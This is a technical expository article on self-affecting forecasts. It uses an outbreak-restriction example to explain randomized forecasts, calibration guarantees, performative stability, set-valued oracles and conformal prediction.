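His general claim still holds, because the defier can use a better rule, which is to go left whenever the announced chance of "left" is 50% or less and right whenever it is more. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. So replacing "left" with "50%" helps only if the defier responds to "50%" by choosing at random with even odds.

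### Matching pennies

Some people do have a reason to choose with even odds. In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Anna wins a dollar if the coins match, and Ben wins one if they differ.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use this game to show what goes wrong if both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If Anna is going to play heads, Ben predicts this and plays tails. Anna predicts his move and plays tails as well, which contradicts the assumption that she was going to play heads. Assuming that she is going to play tails leads to a similar contradiction.

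Game theorists solve this by letting each player choose heads with a 50% chance. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A forecaster whom everyone trusts can accurately announce a 50% chance that Anna will play heads, because this gives Ben no reason to prefer either side, and both can go on choosing at random. If the forecaster announces 60% instead, Ben's best reply is tails, and Anna, who can foresee this, plays tails to match him, so the true chance of heads is 0. If the forecast is 40%, Ben plays heads, Anna does too, and the true chance is 100%.

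For every forecast other than 50%, Anna responds as the determined defier does. They differ at 50% because Ben would profit from any pattern in her choices. Runkle, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives the same reason why tennis players vary their serves and why the American tax authority does not publish fixed rules about what triggers an audit. A defier who hears "50%" from a forecaster with no stake in his choice has no such opponent, so he loses nothing by going left every time.

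A forecaster also cannot assume that people will randomize when it would help her. *Why Be Random? (2019)* quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. It also notes that people and other organisms often seem to behave randomly. In laboratory games like matching pennies, people's choices tend to match the equilibrium odds roughly, but often not exactly.

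### Filling in the jump

In the outbreak example, the true chance drops from 80% to 10% when the forecast reaches 50%. Mathematicians can restore a fixed point by allowing the true chance at exactly 50% to be any value from 10% to 80%. On the graph, this adds a vertical line that joins the two ends of the jump and crosses the diagonal at 50%. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to rules like this one, which can give a set of values instead of one. For a single probability, it guarantees that some forecast lies in its own set if each set is an interval and the graph includes its own edges.

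Drawing the line does not change what the authority does. At a forecast of 50% it still imposes restrictions, and the risk is 10%. The risk would be 50% only if the authority imposed restrictions with a probability of exactly 3/7, because 0.8 − 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.5. If it tossed a fair coin instead, the risk would be 45% and the forecast would still be wrong.

It is not clear why an authority would choose odds of 3/7. Foster and Hart give a reason to randomize near a threshold. If the forecast chance of rain makes taking an umbrella and leaving it equally good, a traveller loses little by deciding at random, and learns how each choice turns out. But this reason doesn't favour any particular odds, and the fixed point requires one exact value.

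The in-between values can also occur when people in a crowd respond differently to the same forecast. Scriven describes an election in which some of a candidate's supporters vote the other way if the forecast shows him winning. Suppose he has 55 supporters among 100 voters, and 10 of them desert him if the forecast is above 50%. He gets 45 votes after such a forecast and 55 otherwise, so no forecast of his vote is accurate. If 5 of the 10 deserted when the forecast was 50%, he would get 50 votes and the forecast would be right.

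Private information can have a similar effect. In 1973 the game theorist John Harsanyi showed that players who each make a definite choice can seem to choose at random if their choices depend on small details that the others cannot see. Suppose the authority combines the forecast with hospital reports that the forecaster never sees. From her point of view, its chance of restricting then rises steeply but continuously around a forecast of 50%, rather than jumping, so the difficulties with steep slopes apply.

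### An oracle that answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues describe an imaginary device for which the filled-in value is real. Their reflective oracle takes a probability p and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program's chance of returning 1 is above p and "no" if it is below. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether its own chance of returning 1 is above one half and then do the opposite, returning 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it gives each answer half the time, the program's chance of returning 1 is exactly one half, which satisfies the oracle's rule. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that an oracle satisfying this rule for all programs at once exists as a mathematical object.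 *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games (2025)* presents a version of the proof that treats each call to the oracle as a coin flip whose odds depend on the question.

The same device can be added to the outbreak example. Suppose the authority imposes restrictions if the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether the chance of an outbreak is above 50%. The chance can't be above 50%, because the oracle would then always answer "yes" and the restrictions would cut the chance to 10%. It can't be below 50% either, because the oracle would then always answer "no" and the chance would be 80%. So it must be exactly 50%, which requires the oracle to answer "yes" with probability 3/7. The authority can follow a fixed rule because the oracle supplies the randomness.

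However, the city's risk is 50% only before the answer arrives. After "yes" it is 10%, and after "no" it is 80%. Likewise, the figure of one half for the contrary program is accurate only for someone who has not seen the oracle's answer. The program always returns 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no", so anyone who took that answer as a forecast of the program's output would be wrong every time.

### A lottery between 49.9% and 50%

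In the outbreak example, a forecaster can produce the same odds without an oracle. She picks her forecast at random, "49.9%" with probability 4/7 and "50%" with probability 3/7, and announces the result. Suppose she does this for seventy cities and announces "49.9%" in exactly forty of them and "50%" in the other thirty.

| Announced forecast | Cities | Restrictions | Expected outbreaks | True chance |
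|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 40 | none | 32 | 80% |
| 50% | 30 | imposed | 3 | 10% |
| Average: 49.94% | 70 | | 35 | 50% |

Outbreaks happen in half the cities, and the average forecast is almost exactly one half. The forecaster needs only two different forecasts to achieve this. In a related setting, *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that a forecaster who randomizes never needs more different forecasts than there are possible outcomes.

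The lottery gets the average right, but the announced forecast is about 30 points too low in forty of the cities and 40 points too high in the other thirty. Keeping the draws secret would make things worse, because no authority would then impose restrictions, and about 56 of the seventy cities would have outbreaks. The average comes out right only because each authority reacts to its own draw. The coin in the envelope, by contrast, succeeds half the time only because the defier cannot react to it. Randomization therefore helps only when the subject does not react to the draw, or when forecasts are judged only on averages.

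Perdomo shows that even a demanding test based on averages can miss errors in individual cases. In his example, the true chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. No single forecast is accurate, but choosing at random with equal probability between 50% and a slightly higher number is right on average. If the two numbers are close enough, this method also comes as close as we like to passing any test that weights errors by a continuous function of the forecast. Such a function gives the two forecasts almost the same weight, so their opposite errors nearly cancel.

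The errors in Perdomo's example are only one point, but the much larger errors in the outbreak lottery cancel in the same way. Checking calibration separately for the cities that heard "49.9%" would reveal the mistake.

A forecast can pass these tests without being informative. In Perdomo's example, the mix has an expected squared penalty of about 0.25, close to the worst any forecast can get, whereas a forecast of 0 would have a penalty of only 0.01. The penalty in the outbreak lottery is also about 0.25. A hospital that knew the authority's rule could instead plan for an 80% risk after hearing "49.9%" and a 10% risk after hearing "50%", which would reduce its expected penalty to 0.13.

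Farina and Perdomo extend the idea from single forecasts to whole predictive models. They prove that a lottery over models can be performatively stable, meaning that whoever runs it has no reason to retrain, even where no single model is stable and however abruptly people respond. They apply this to the Wisconsin schools and note that students would respond to their own prediction, not to the lottery. In the outbreak example, a fixed forecast of 50% would do no better than the lottery across the seventy cities, since half of them had outbreaks. But that overall result doesn't help a city that heard "49.9%" and faced an 80% risk.

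The lottery also leads to more outbreaks. Announcing 50% in all seventy cities would be wrong everywhere, but only about 7 cities would have outbreaks, compared with 35 under the lottery. To get the average right, the forecaster has to leave forty randomly chosen cities without restrictions.

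## Can a forecaster stay calibrated when outcomes move away from each forecast?

A forecaster who has no accurate forecast to announce may still hope that her errors will balance out over many cases. She is calibrated if they balance separately for each value she forecasts. In the 1980s statisticians showed that no fixed method can guarantee calibration. Later methods guarantee a weaker form of it, even when people hear each forecast and move away from it.

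### An adversary who can work out the forecast

In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid studied a forecaster who starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events, and updates it as results come in. He proved that she must be certain she will turn out to be calibrated. He doubted that any prior could justify this certainty by being calibrated on every sequence.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecaster who derives her forecasts from a prior can stay calibrated in this situation. Her prior and the results so far determine her next forecast, so an adversary who knows both can calculate it. Suppose he sets the chance of rain to f(p) whenever she forecasts p, where f(p) never equals p. If she forecasts 30% on many days, it rains on a share f(0.3) of them, which is not 30%. The same happens with every other value she forecasts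 on many days, even though her prior implies that she is certain to be calibrated.

The response function in the outbreak example is a rule of this kind. The argument applies to any method that turns past results into one definite number, even if the forecaster has no prior. Keeping the number secret doesn't help if the adversary knows the method and has time to run it, as Scriven's contrarian would.

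### Drawing the forecast by lot

In 1998, Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* showed that a forecaster can get around this by randomizing her forecasts. Some randomized methods keep her calibrated in the long run whatever the sequence of events, whereas every method without randomization fails on some sequence. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that the long-run guarantee holds even when she is forecasting an opponent's behaviour.

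In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual opponent as someone who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomization. He may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose today's outcome without seeing today's random draw. Under these rules, the calibration error after n forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

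The authority in the outbreak example hears the forecast before it acts, so it does not have this handicap. The forecaster therefore needs a different guarantee, which limits the tests a checker may apply to her record.

### A proof for smooth tests

A test gives each forecast p a weight c(p) between −1 and 1. The checker multiplies each error y − p, where y is the outcome, by its weight and adds up the results. The forecaster passes if the total stays small compared with the number of forecasts. A constant weight tests whether her forecasts match the outcomes on average, and a weight that is large only near 50% tests this for forecasts near 50%.

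She can easily pass the constant test by keeping a running total of her errors and announcing 100% if the total is zero or more, and 0% if it is negative. After announcing 100% her error is 0 or −1, and after announcing 0% it is 0 or 1, so the total always stays between −1 and 1. After 1,000 forecasts her average error is at most a thousandth, whatever the outcomes were. A checker needs more tests because these absurd forecasts pass this one.

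Suppose there are k tests, c₁ to cₖ, and she keeps a running total for each, E₁ to Eₖ. Before each announcement she considers every possible forecast p and calculates

S(p) = E₁c₁(p) + … + Eₖcₖ(p).

If S(1) is zero or more, she announces 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, she announces 0. In the remaining case, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If the tests are continuous, S equals zero somewhere in between, and she announces a point p where it does. In all three cases, (y − p)S(p) is zero or negative for any outcome y.

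Now add up the squares of the k totals. Each new forecast changes this sum by

2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)²(c₁(p)² + … + cₖ(p)²).

The first term is never positive, and the second is at most k. After n forecasts the sum of squares is therefore at most kn, so no single total is larger than √(kn). The average weighted error on each test is its total divided by n, so it is at most √(k/n). With four tests and 10,000 forecasts, this bound is 0.02.

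Perdomo gives a more general form of this proof. The method comes from *Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), which proves that for any continuous strategy of betting against the forecasts, some way of forecasting is ideal against it.

The proof assumes nothing about how y is determined, so it still holds if the authority hears the forecast before acting. Unlike the 1954 proofs, it requires only the tests to be continuous, so the response can have jumps of any size.

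In the outbreak example, suppose the checker uses a triangular test around each multiple of 5%. The test at 45% gives full weight to a forecast of 45%, falling to zero at 40% and 50%. All the forecasts it covers are below the threshold, so outbreaks follow them 80% of the time. Their errors average more than 0.3 and nothing cancels them, so to pass, the forecaster can make such forecasts only rarely. The same is true of forecasts clearly above 50%, whose errors average −0.4 or lower. Her forecasts therefore cluster just below and just above 50%, where errors of opposite sign fall under the same test. The errors cancel when four forecasts in seven are just below the threshold, which is the lottery described in the last section. With this method, the forecaster can find those odds from the record alone, without knowing how the authority will respond.

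### Why the secret draw needs only two neighbouring values

If a test jumps at some value, S may jump from positive to negative without ever equaling zero. The forecaster can fix this by choosing at random between a number just below the jump and one just above it, with probabilities that make the average of S zero. If y is the same whichever number she draws, the expected value of (y − p)S(p) is then almost zero, and the rest of the proof still holds. Vovk describes this randomization as smearing the tests until they are continuous.

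*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Vovk and Shafer with the general theorem that randomized forecasts can pass any countable set of well-behaved tests. It adds that the forecaster must calculate her forecasts more and more finely over time. If she always rounds to the same number of decimal places, an adversary can again make her fail a test.

Randomizing fails if the forecast drawn affects the outcome y, as it does in the outbreak example, because both errors then push the totals further from zero. Any forecaster, whether she randomizes or not, will therefore fail a test that only separates forecasts below 50% from the others.

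### From a running record to a single predictor

The proof above covers one long series of announcements. Perdomo turns the series into a predictor that an institution could use on new cases. In his setting, each case comes with known facts x, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and the event might be heart disease. The forecast can change the patient's treatment and habits, and so the chance of disease, but not the history. A randomized predictor draws its forecast p from a distribution that may depend on x. The chance of the event can be any function of x and p.

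He requires the average of c(x, p)(y − p) to be within a small margin ε of zero for every test c in a chosen class. Because the tests can depend on x, the errors must balance within groups as well as overall, for example among smokers whose forecasts are near 20%. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. For yes-or-no events, it is equivalent to requiring that none of the allowed tests can distinguish the real record from an imitation made by tossing a coin with chance p of yes for each case.

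To find such a predictor, the forecaster works through n cases. Before each case she fixes a rule that turns facts into a forecast. She then announces the rule's forecast, observes the outcome and updates the rule by a method like the one in the proof. For each new case after these, she picks one of the n rules at random, with equal chances, and announces its forecast.

This works because she fixed each rule before its case arrived, so the error in that case is a fair sample of the errors the rule would make on new cases. Some samples are too high and some too low, but over many rounds the differences largely cancel. The random predictor's average error is therefore close to the average error in the record, which the method has kept small.

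For k tests, Perdomo's bound on the error, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

With 100 tests and 95% certainty, 10,000 cases give a bound of about 0.21, which is too loose to be very useful. A million cases reduce it to 0.021. The error is of order 1/√n, so dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many cases. No method can improve on this order without further assumptions, because even when forecasts affect nothing and the only test is the overall average, the forecaster still has to estimate an unknown probability from the outcomes, as with a biased coin.

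The response may jump at a threshold, since Perdomo assumes only that the outcome has a bounded range. He does need the response to be the same in the new cases as in the n recorded ones. This is plausible for patients in a large health system but less so for governments, which face few outbreaks and may change their rules between them.

### Mixtures that give no reason to retrain

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends these ideas to forecasts that change the facts about people as well as the outcomes, as when applicants adjust what they report to a bank. Farina and Perdomo base their result on regret, a standard measure for methods that learn one step at a time. The regret of a sequence of models is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A method is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero even when an opponent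 chooses the data after seeing each model.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if a forecaster runs any no-regret method for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random, the mixture is performatively stable up to the regret per round. The proof is short because low regret and stability are such similar conditions. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that the sequence of models produced. Stability means that the same holds on new data produced by the mixture, and the coin-toss argument accounts for the difference between the two sets of data.

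The simplest no-regret method for the outbreak example is to announce, for each city, the share of earlier cities that had an outbreak, which amounts to retraining on all the data so far. When the forecast is below 50%, outbreaks happen 80% of the time, so the share tends to rise. When it is 50% or more, they happen 10% of the time, so the share tends to fall. The forecasts settle near 50%, with about four below it for every three at or above it. By Farina and Perdomo's bound for the squared penalty, the mixture of forecasts after 1,000 cities is within (ln 1,000 + 1)/1,000, or about 0.008, of being stable in expectation.

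How fast the gap closes depends on the penalty. A penalty is convex if blending two models' settings never gives a higher penalty than the same blend of their penalties, and strongly convex if it also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

| Penalty | Method | Distance from stability after T models |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each result | order 1/√T |
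| Strongly convex | Gradient descent, or retraining on all data | order (log T)/T |
| Squared or logarithmic, for a linear model with d parameters | A method that also tracks how the penalty curves | order d(log T)/T |

None of these rates requires the response to be smooth or weak, and the forecaster doesn't need a model of it. The results also cover several forecasters who affect each other, such as competing navigation apps, however many there are, as long as each uses a no-regret method. They also cover data that depend on every model released so far, as when years of music recommendations shape a listener's taste, but there the guarantee is for the sequence of models, not for a lottery over them.

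A stable model can be hard to find even when one exists. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study a number ρ that measures how strongly the data respond to the model, relative to how sharply the penalty curves. For a single probability and the squared penalty, ρ is the steepest slope of the response function. Retraining converges if ρ is below 1. They prove that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a nearly stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many strategies, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The difficulty comes from having many parameters; for one probability with a continuous response, a forecaster can find the accurate value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Randomizing over models avoids the difficulty, because the mixture only has to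 do well on average.

The no-regret approach may need many releases. At a rate of 1/√T, getting a mixture a hundred times closer to stability takes 10,000 times as many models, and a large platform may be able to release only a few dozen a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters and a distance ε from stability. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 then only about doubles the number of releases. They also prove that no method can do much better when ε is small.

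The same paper shows that the forecaster can do without the lottery if the penalty is well behaved and ρ is at most 1, because the average of the models in a mixture found by the paper's method is then itself stable. This fails in the outbreak example, where the average of the lottery is just under 50% and announcing it leaves the risk at 80%. For some penalties that are not convex, every mixture is at least 0.25 from stable, so the guarantee doesn't extend directly to neural networks, whose penalties are generally not convex in their parameters.

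### What calibration can hide

A checker who rounds forecasts to the nearest percentage point will find nothing wrong with the outbreak lottery, because he groups 49.9% with 50%. He will see the different outbreak rates, 80% and 10%, only if he checks the two forecasts separately.

Statisticians often split the average squared penalty into a calibration score, which measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures the uncertainty that remains within each group of forecasts. For the lottery, the total is the same however the checker groups the forecasts.

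| Grouping | Calibration score | Refinement score | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% and 50% together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 49.9% and 50% apart | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

When the checker groups them together, nearly half of the penalty looks like unavoidable uncertainty about outbreaks, but it is forecast error.

Smooth tests detect almost as little of the lottery's error as rounding does. For example, a test whose weight falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 45% to 0 at 55% gives 49.9% a weight of 0.51 and 50% a weight of 0.50, so the lottery's weighted average error is only about 0.002. With a weight of 1 below 50% and 0 from 50% up, the error is 0.17.

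It therefore matters which tests a guarantee covers. Perdomo writes in his abstract that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, and the methods he uses to support this pass tests that are continuous in the forecast. In the outbreak example, a test with a weight of 1 below the threshold and −1 at or above it is discontinuous, and every forecaster averages at least 0.3 on it, with or without randomization. The test is reasonable because the authority treats the two groups of cities differently, and a checker who knows the threshold at which people act should separate the forecasts there.

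Calibration can also be nearly worthless even when no such test catches the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared penalty of 0 and the second has 0.25.

The rain in that example falls regardless of the forecast, but the same can happen when people respond to forecasts. In Perdomo's example from the last section, the event's chance is one percentage point above low forecasts and one point below high ones. The lottery's penalty of 0.25 there equals the variance of the outcome, so its forecasts explain none of the variation, although announcing 0% would have made the event almost perfectly predictable.

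A forecaster who learns from her record will not discover this. If she announces the share of past cases in which the event happened, the one-point gap moves her towards 50% from either side, and that is the worst forecast. Perdomo concludes that methods of this kind lead to stability, not to the lowest penalty. In the outbreak example, by contrast, no fixed forecast does noticeably better than the stable lottery. Her record looks the same in both cases, with forecasts near 50% and the event happening half the time, so she cannot tell from it whether a very different forecast would have done better. To find out, she would have to announce one and see how people respond.

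## Can a vaguer forecast be right when no precise one is?

In the outbreak example, no precise probability is accurate once the agency announces it. The agency could instead say that the risk is between 10% and 80%, which is right if the true chance after the announcement is in that range. A vaguer forecast can therefore be right when every precise one is wrong, although carelessly chosen categories can also make an accurate forecast impossible.

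### Reports with only a few categories

Suppose again that when a forecast p is announced, people respond so that the event happens with chance 1 − p, which makes 50% the only accurate forecast. If the forecaster may say only "yes" or "no", and people take these to mean 100% and 0%, then "yes" makes the event impossible and "no" makes it certain. "Likely" and "unlikely" also fail if people hear them as 75% and 25%, because the event then has a 25% chance after "likely" and a 75% chance after "unlikely". The forecaster needs a third category, such as "about even" for chances from 40% to 60%. If people hear that as 50%, the event has a 50% chance and the forecast is right.

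A category can also be so wide that it hides the problem. In the outbreak example, suppose the agency calls a risk below 5% "negligible" and any higher risk "appreciable". After a report of "negligible", the authority does nothing and the risk is 80%, so the report is false. After a report of "appreciable", the risk is 10% if the authority restricts and 80% if it doesn't, and both are above 5%. The agency can therefore always report "appreciable" and be right, but a hospital cannot tell from that report how many staff to hire.

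The width of the categories matters less than where their boundaries fall. If the agency divides the scale into "below 50%" and "50% or more", each category covers half the scale, but either report would be false once announced.

### Which end of the range do readers act on?

Whether an interval is right depends on what its readers do with it. The authority's rule is to restrict at 50% or more, but a range from 30% to 60% falls on both sides of that threshold. A cautious authority might apply the rule to the top of the range, a reluctant one to the bottom, and others to the middle, so a different interval is right for each.

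| The authority acts on | Narrowest range that is right, in whole percentages | What it does | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top | 10% to 50% | restricts | 10% |
| The middle | 19% to 80% | nothing | 80% |
| The bottom | 49% to 80% | nothing | 80% |

An agency's forecast can be badly wrong if the agency misjudges which part of a range its reader goes by. If it announces "10% to 50%" to an authority that goes by the middle, the authority does nothing and the risk is 80%. If it announces "49% to 80%" to an authority that goes by the top, the authority acts and the risk is 10%. A forecast of "10% to 80%" is right whether the authority goes by the bottom, middle or top.

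In every row, the true chance is at one end of the range. A hospital that hears "10% to 50%" and plans for the middle, 30%, prepares for three times the actual risk of 10%.

### A rule for choosing the set

Heitzig proposes a general method for finding such reports. His oracle gives a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so it never has to choose among several accurate answers.

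Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle reports the set C. If C contains a single number p, f(C) is the response function r(p). The method also needs a value of f for the empty set, which Heitzig interprets as a refusal to answer.

Heitzig thinks it is too weak to require only that f(C) lie in C. The range from 0 to 100% always meets this requirement. Asking for the smallest such set doesn't help, because for the founder whose startup has self-consistent chances of 10%, 80% and 90%, the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both qualify, and neither contains the other. The requirement also covers only readers who act on the whole report. "10% to 50%" is right for an authority that acts on the top of the range, but if that authority finds 10% most believable and acts on that, the risk is 80%, outside the range.

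Heitzig therefore requires what he calls strong self-consistency. Each subset of C, including the empty set and C itself, would lead to some chance if readers acted as though that subset had been the report. C must consist of exactly these chances. So however readers narrow the report down, the resulting chance is in C, and every chance in C would result from some reading of the report.

To show that such a set always exists, let F(C) be the set of chances that the parts of C lead to. Adding members to C gives it more parts, so F(C) can only gain members. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any rule with this property has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged.

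To prove this, call a set C safe if F(C) lies inside C, and let M be the set of numbers that belong to every safe set. (The whole range from 0 to 1 is safe, so there is at least one.) M is part of each safe set C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for every safe set, F(M) lies inside M, and M is itself safe. Then F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also safe and therefore contains M. Since each contains the other, F(M) = M. M is also the smallest solution, because every solution is a safe set and so contains M.

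The proof does not require the response to be continuous, so the set exists even if the response jumps at any number of thresholds, in either direction. The set is never empty, because it always contains the event's chance of happening when the forecaster refuses to give a forecast.

### The outbreak example, from the empty report upward

The oracle can find the set by starting from the empty report and repeatedly applying F. In the outbreak example this takes three rounds.

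| Set so far | What follows from each part of it | Next set |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No report: 80% | 80% |
| 80% | No report: 80%. "80%": 10% | 10% and 80% |
| 10% and 80% | No report: 80%. "10%": 80%. "80%": 10%. Both: 10% or 80%, depending on the authority | 10% and 80% |

The third round adds nothing new, so the answer is the pair of 10% and 80%. This holds whether the authority acts on the higher or the lower figure when it hears both, as long as it either restricts fully or does nothing. If it tossed a fair coin whenever a report had figures on both sides of 50%, the risk after hearing the pair would be 45%, and the answer would be 10%, 45% and 80%.

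Philosophers have used ranges similarly for statements about probability that refer to themselves. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, interprets a language whose sentences can describe their own probabilities, and gives some of them only a range of values. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* looks for indeterminate states of belief that do not undermine themselves. Take the sentence "Your credence in this sentence is below one half". A credence of 0 makes it true, which calls for a credence of 1, and a credence of 1 makes it false, which calls for a credence of 0. The pair of 0 and 1 therefore reproduces itself, as 10% and 80% do in the outbreak example.

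### Where the method needs a rising response

Heitzig's paper is a preprint, and its simplest result, for oracles that may report only intervals, does not cover the outbreak example. The result assumes that the response is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that the response to a range always lies within the span of responses to its individual values. The smallest strongly self-consistent interval then runs from the chance with no report to the accurate forecast reached by starting there and repeatedly updating. If the founder's startup has a 40% chance when the oracle refuses to answer, updating from there leads down to 10%, so the interval is 10% to 40% and leaves out 80% and 90%.

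Without these assumptions, the answer may not be a single continuous range. In Heitzig's worked example, wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull the chance of success towards 40%. The answer is then everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values up to 40%. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every accurate single forecast, and in this example it gives 10% to 90%.

He leaves open which version is better. The oracle's designers must choose one, and in this case their choice determines whether the founder hears about the 90% outcome at all. They must also decide whether to allow all sets or only intervals.

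When the response falls smoothly, the method can give an interval even though a single number would do. For the 1,000 residents with separate thresholds, a forecast of 47% was almost exactly right. The method instead gives 24% to 80%, because the chance is 80% with no report, announcing 80% leads to 24%, and the interval must contain both. If the response doesn't depend on the forecast at all, the method returns the ordinary single number.

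Computing the set can be harder than in the outbreak example, because the rounds may go on forever, each adding a value closer to some limit. If the response is continuous and the oracle adds the limits to its report, the rounds approach the right answer. Heitzig shows how to make the calculation stop by rounding the ends of an interval outwards, for example to whole percentages, though the result may be slightly too wide.

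### What a reader can learn from the set

A report of "10% or 80%" excludes 50%, the forecast that many of the other methods arrive at, but leaves open which figure will hold and why. Someone who knew only the risks with and without restrictions could have written it without any theory, by listing every chance that any report could bring about. Heitzig considers this simpler approach but rejects it because the list is usually far too wide. For the founder, it would run from 5% to 95%. In the outbreak example, the list is the same as Heitzig's answer.

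The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. If the authority picks 80% from the pair and acts on it, the risk is 10%, and if it picks 10%, the risk is 80%. The oracle's report contains the true chance in both cases, but the number the authority chose is wrong.

The guarantee fails if different readers choose different numbers from the pair. Suppose the 1,000 residents all have a threshold of 50%. If half choose 80% and half choose 10%, only half stay at home and the risk is 45%, which is neither number. The interval from 10% to 80% would still have been right.

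### Paying a forecaster for an honest range

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. Rewarding an honest range is much harder, even when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, single-number scoring rule can make an honest report of a lower and an upper probability strictly the best one. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, go further and show that a rule that never scores a dishonest range above the honest one must give every report the same score.

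Suppose a forecaster has no idea about the chance of rain and honestly reports "0 to 100%". If no other report may pay her more on average under any chance she considers possible, hers must pay at least as much on average as every other report, whatever the chance is. A second forecaster, who is sure the chance is 30%, must not gain by reporting "0 to 100%", so the two reports pay the same on average when the chance is 30%. The average payment for "30%" minus the average payment for "0 to 100%" is a straight line when plotted against the chance of rain. The line never rises above zero and touches zero at 30%, so it must be zero everywhere, which means the two reports pay the same on average whatever the chance of rain. The same reasoning applies to every range.

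Singh and colleagues get around this by having the reader tell the forecaster in advance how he will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging over it or preparing for the worst case. He also pays her a share of what the decision earns him. She then loses nothing by being honest, but she may gain nothing either, because a reader who averages treats "10% to 80%" just like "45%". So the reader instead tells her only the odds of each rule and draws one at random after he hears her report, which makes honesty strictly best for her.

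This would be hard to apply to the outbreak example. The argument identifies a range by the actions its probabilities would justify. The authority has only two actions, so payments based on those actions could not distinguish a belief of 60% from one of 90%. The proof also assumes that the report does not change the chance of the event.

Heitzig's design avoids scoring sets. A program privately predicts the single probability that would follow each possible report, and a separate fixed procedure computes the set from these predictions. After the oracle publishes the set, its designers can score the prediction for that report in the ordinary way. They never see what would have followed the other reports, a weakness Heitzig lists as an open question. An oracle that always announces "10% or 80%" gets no evidence about what the authority would do on hearing "80%", which it needs to know to compute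 the set.

### Sets of outcomes that must hold after publication

A forecaster can publish a prediction set instead of a range of probabilities. This is a list or range of outcomes that should contain the actual one a stated share of the time, such as 90%. Conformal prediction is a common way to build one. The forecaster tests her model on cases she has set aside, finds the error size that 90% of them stay within, and includes every outcome within that distance of a new prediction. This works if new cases resemble the old ones, which they may not if people react to the model.

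Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* when such sets can still hold after repeated retraining has made a model stable. Their answer depends on a number L. For a single yes-or-no event, L is the steepest slope of the response function, like ρ in the last section.

If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every such setting without listing all possible outcomes. The proof compares two nearly identical settings. In one, the true chance is always 0.1 percentage points above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99.9%. In the other, it is always 0.1 percentage points below, down to a minimum of 0.1%. The accurate forecast is 99.9% in the first and 0.1% in the second, so a useful prediction set must be "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. But for any given forecast the two chances differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a forecaster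 could rarely tell from a hundred cases which setting applies. With more cases, the same argument works with a smaller gap.

If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs more data. Suppose the true chance is a + 0.9p, where p is the forecast, so L is 0.9. If a is 5%, the accurate forecast is 50%, and if a is 6%, it is 60%. The feedback multiplies an error in a by ten, so the forecaster must estimate a ten times as precisely, which takes about a hundred times as many cases as she would need without feedback. In general the factor is 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5.

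Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their method on a public credit-scoring dataset, with simulated reactions by the applicants. The method retrains the model repeatedly, averages the later versions, releases that average and measures its errors on new data collected afterwards. Its coverage stayed close to 90%, though its ranges were much wider when reactions were strong. Ranges based on data from before the release fell well below 90% coverage as reactions grew stronger.

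Other methods give different guarantees. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, Csillag and others (2025) make sets wide enough to hold under people's worst plausible reaction, so they don't need to know where retraining will settle, but the sets may be wider than necessary. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts a threshold to keep a chosen measure of average loss within a limit throughout retraining.

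These results are consistent with Perdomo's finding that forecasters can stay calibrated no matter how abruptly people respond, because a 50% forecast can be calibrated even when the prediction set rules nothing out.

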